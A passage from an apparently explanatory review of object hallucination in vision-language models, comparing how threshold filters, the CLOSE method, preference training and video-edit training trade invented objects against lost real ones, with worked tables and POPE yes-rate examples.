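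Training on edited pairs is more direct, because the same question has different right answers before and after the edit. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) applies this to video, with edits such as erasing an object partway through a clip. Its training and test data contain 144,000 video-question pairs. The trained model improved by 24.0% on the paper's own test and also did better on general video tests such as TempCompass and MVBench. The general results are better evidence that the training carries over to other tests than six answers on AMBER. But these gains cover many skills, so they don't show how often the model still reports a plausible object that never appeared.

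### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

Any method that rejects doubtful objects needs a threshold for how much doubt to accept. In an invented example, a model describes a set of ball games and names 100 large real objects, 60 real ones that are small or half hidden, and 40 balls that aren't there. A filter then removes every object that scores below the threshold.

| Threshold | Invented balls left | Small real objects left | Large real objects left | Share invented | Real objects kept |
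|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 48 | 99 | 12% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 24 | 95 | 6% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 80 | 2% | 54% |

A threshold of 0.6 gives the lowest share of invented objects, but it discards nearly half of the objects the model identified correctly. These losses are concentrated in the cases where a reader most needs help. A blurred ball in flight scores about as low as a ball that isn't there, so a strict filter would remove the ball from many photographs that do show one.

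Wang and Lai measured such a curve in November 2026. Their system, CLOSE, interrupts a model when it names an object and asks it separately whether that object is in the image. The models they tested correctly answered no for between 44% and 62% of the objects they had invented. CLOSE combines the answer with signals from inside the model and filters out a chosen share of all the named objects, real or not. Without CLOSE, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones in 500 descriptions.

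| Share refused | Invented objects left | Real objects lost | Inventions removed per extra real object lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 0.1 |

The first step is a good tradeoff, but the last removes only 16 invented objects while losing 136 real ones. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B did better. After Wang and Lai excluded known scoring mistakes, such as counting the colour orange as a fruit, refusing 20% cut its invented objects from 313 to 67 and lost 47 of 1,212 real objects.

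Methods with no explicit threshold can also lower recall. Lee examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained on preference data to make its descriptions more accurate. All four hallucinated less, but their recall fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. Lee then made the original model stop earlier to match the recall of each trained version. For three of the four, stopping early reproduced between 58% and 86% of the fall in CHAIRi. The best of them, RLAIF-V, had cut CHAIRi by 11 points, but at equal recall its CHAIRi was only 4 to 5 points lower than the original model's.

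*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's attention, which shortened descriptions from 61 words to 30 and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. But *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports a method that invented fewer objects on AMBER and named slightly more real ones, although most of the methods it was compared with named fewer real ones.

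A lower yes rate does not by itself show that a model has improved. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about objects in the image and 50 about absent ones. It says "yes" to 45 of the present objects and 20 of the absent ones, so its yes rate is 65% and its accuracy is 75%. One remedy changes these counts to 44 and 8, and another changes them to 36 and 16. Both lower the yes rate to 52%, but the first raises accuracy to 86% while the second reduces it to 70%.

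Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in the other direction with visual contrastive decoding, which made the model say "yes" more often. The method subtracts the scores the model gives each answer when shown a noisy version of the picture. On POPE's random COCO questions, the yes rate rose from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from GQA, where the yes rate was already above half, it rose from 54.0% to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Bendre and colleagues matched the POPE accuracy of such methods by adding one constant to the log-odds of "yes" for every question, which uses no information about any picture.

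### Still images and activity videos

The results for SSAV, COAD, CLOSE and the ORIC training all come from still images. Even in SSAV's baseball example, which involves an activity, the detector searched only one photograph. In a video, its mistakes would add up across frames, as they do across sets of pictures. If it wrongly found a ball in 2% of frames, and these errors were independent, it would report a ball in 48% of 32-frame clips that contain none. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors, but the detector would then miss more balls that are visible for only a moment.

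*Taming Hallucinations* trained and tested on video, but an object vanishing partway through a clip is an unusual event. In the cooking video of Seth and colleagues, carrots never appear, so there is no disappearance to detect. *CounterVid* (2026) also trains on edited videos, but it targets mistakes about actions and their order, and its filter discards any proposed action that relies on an absent object. A closer match would be pairs of cooking videos, one where the cook adds carrots and one where the cook adds only eggs, with the same question about carrots for both.
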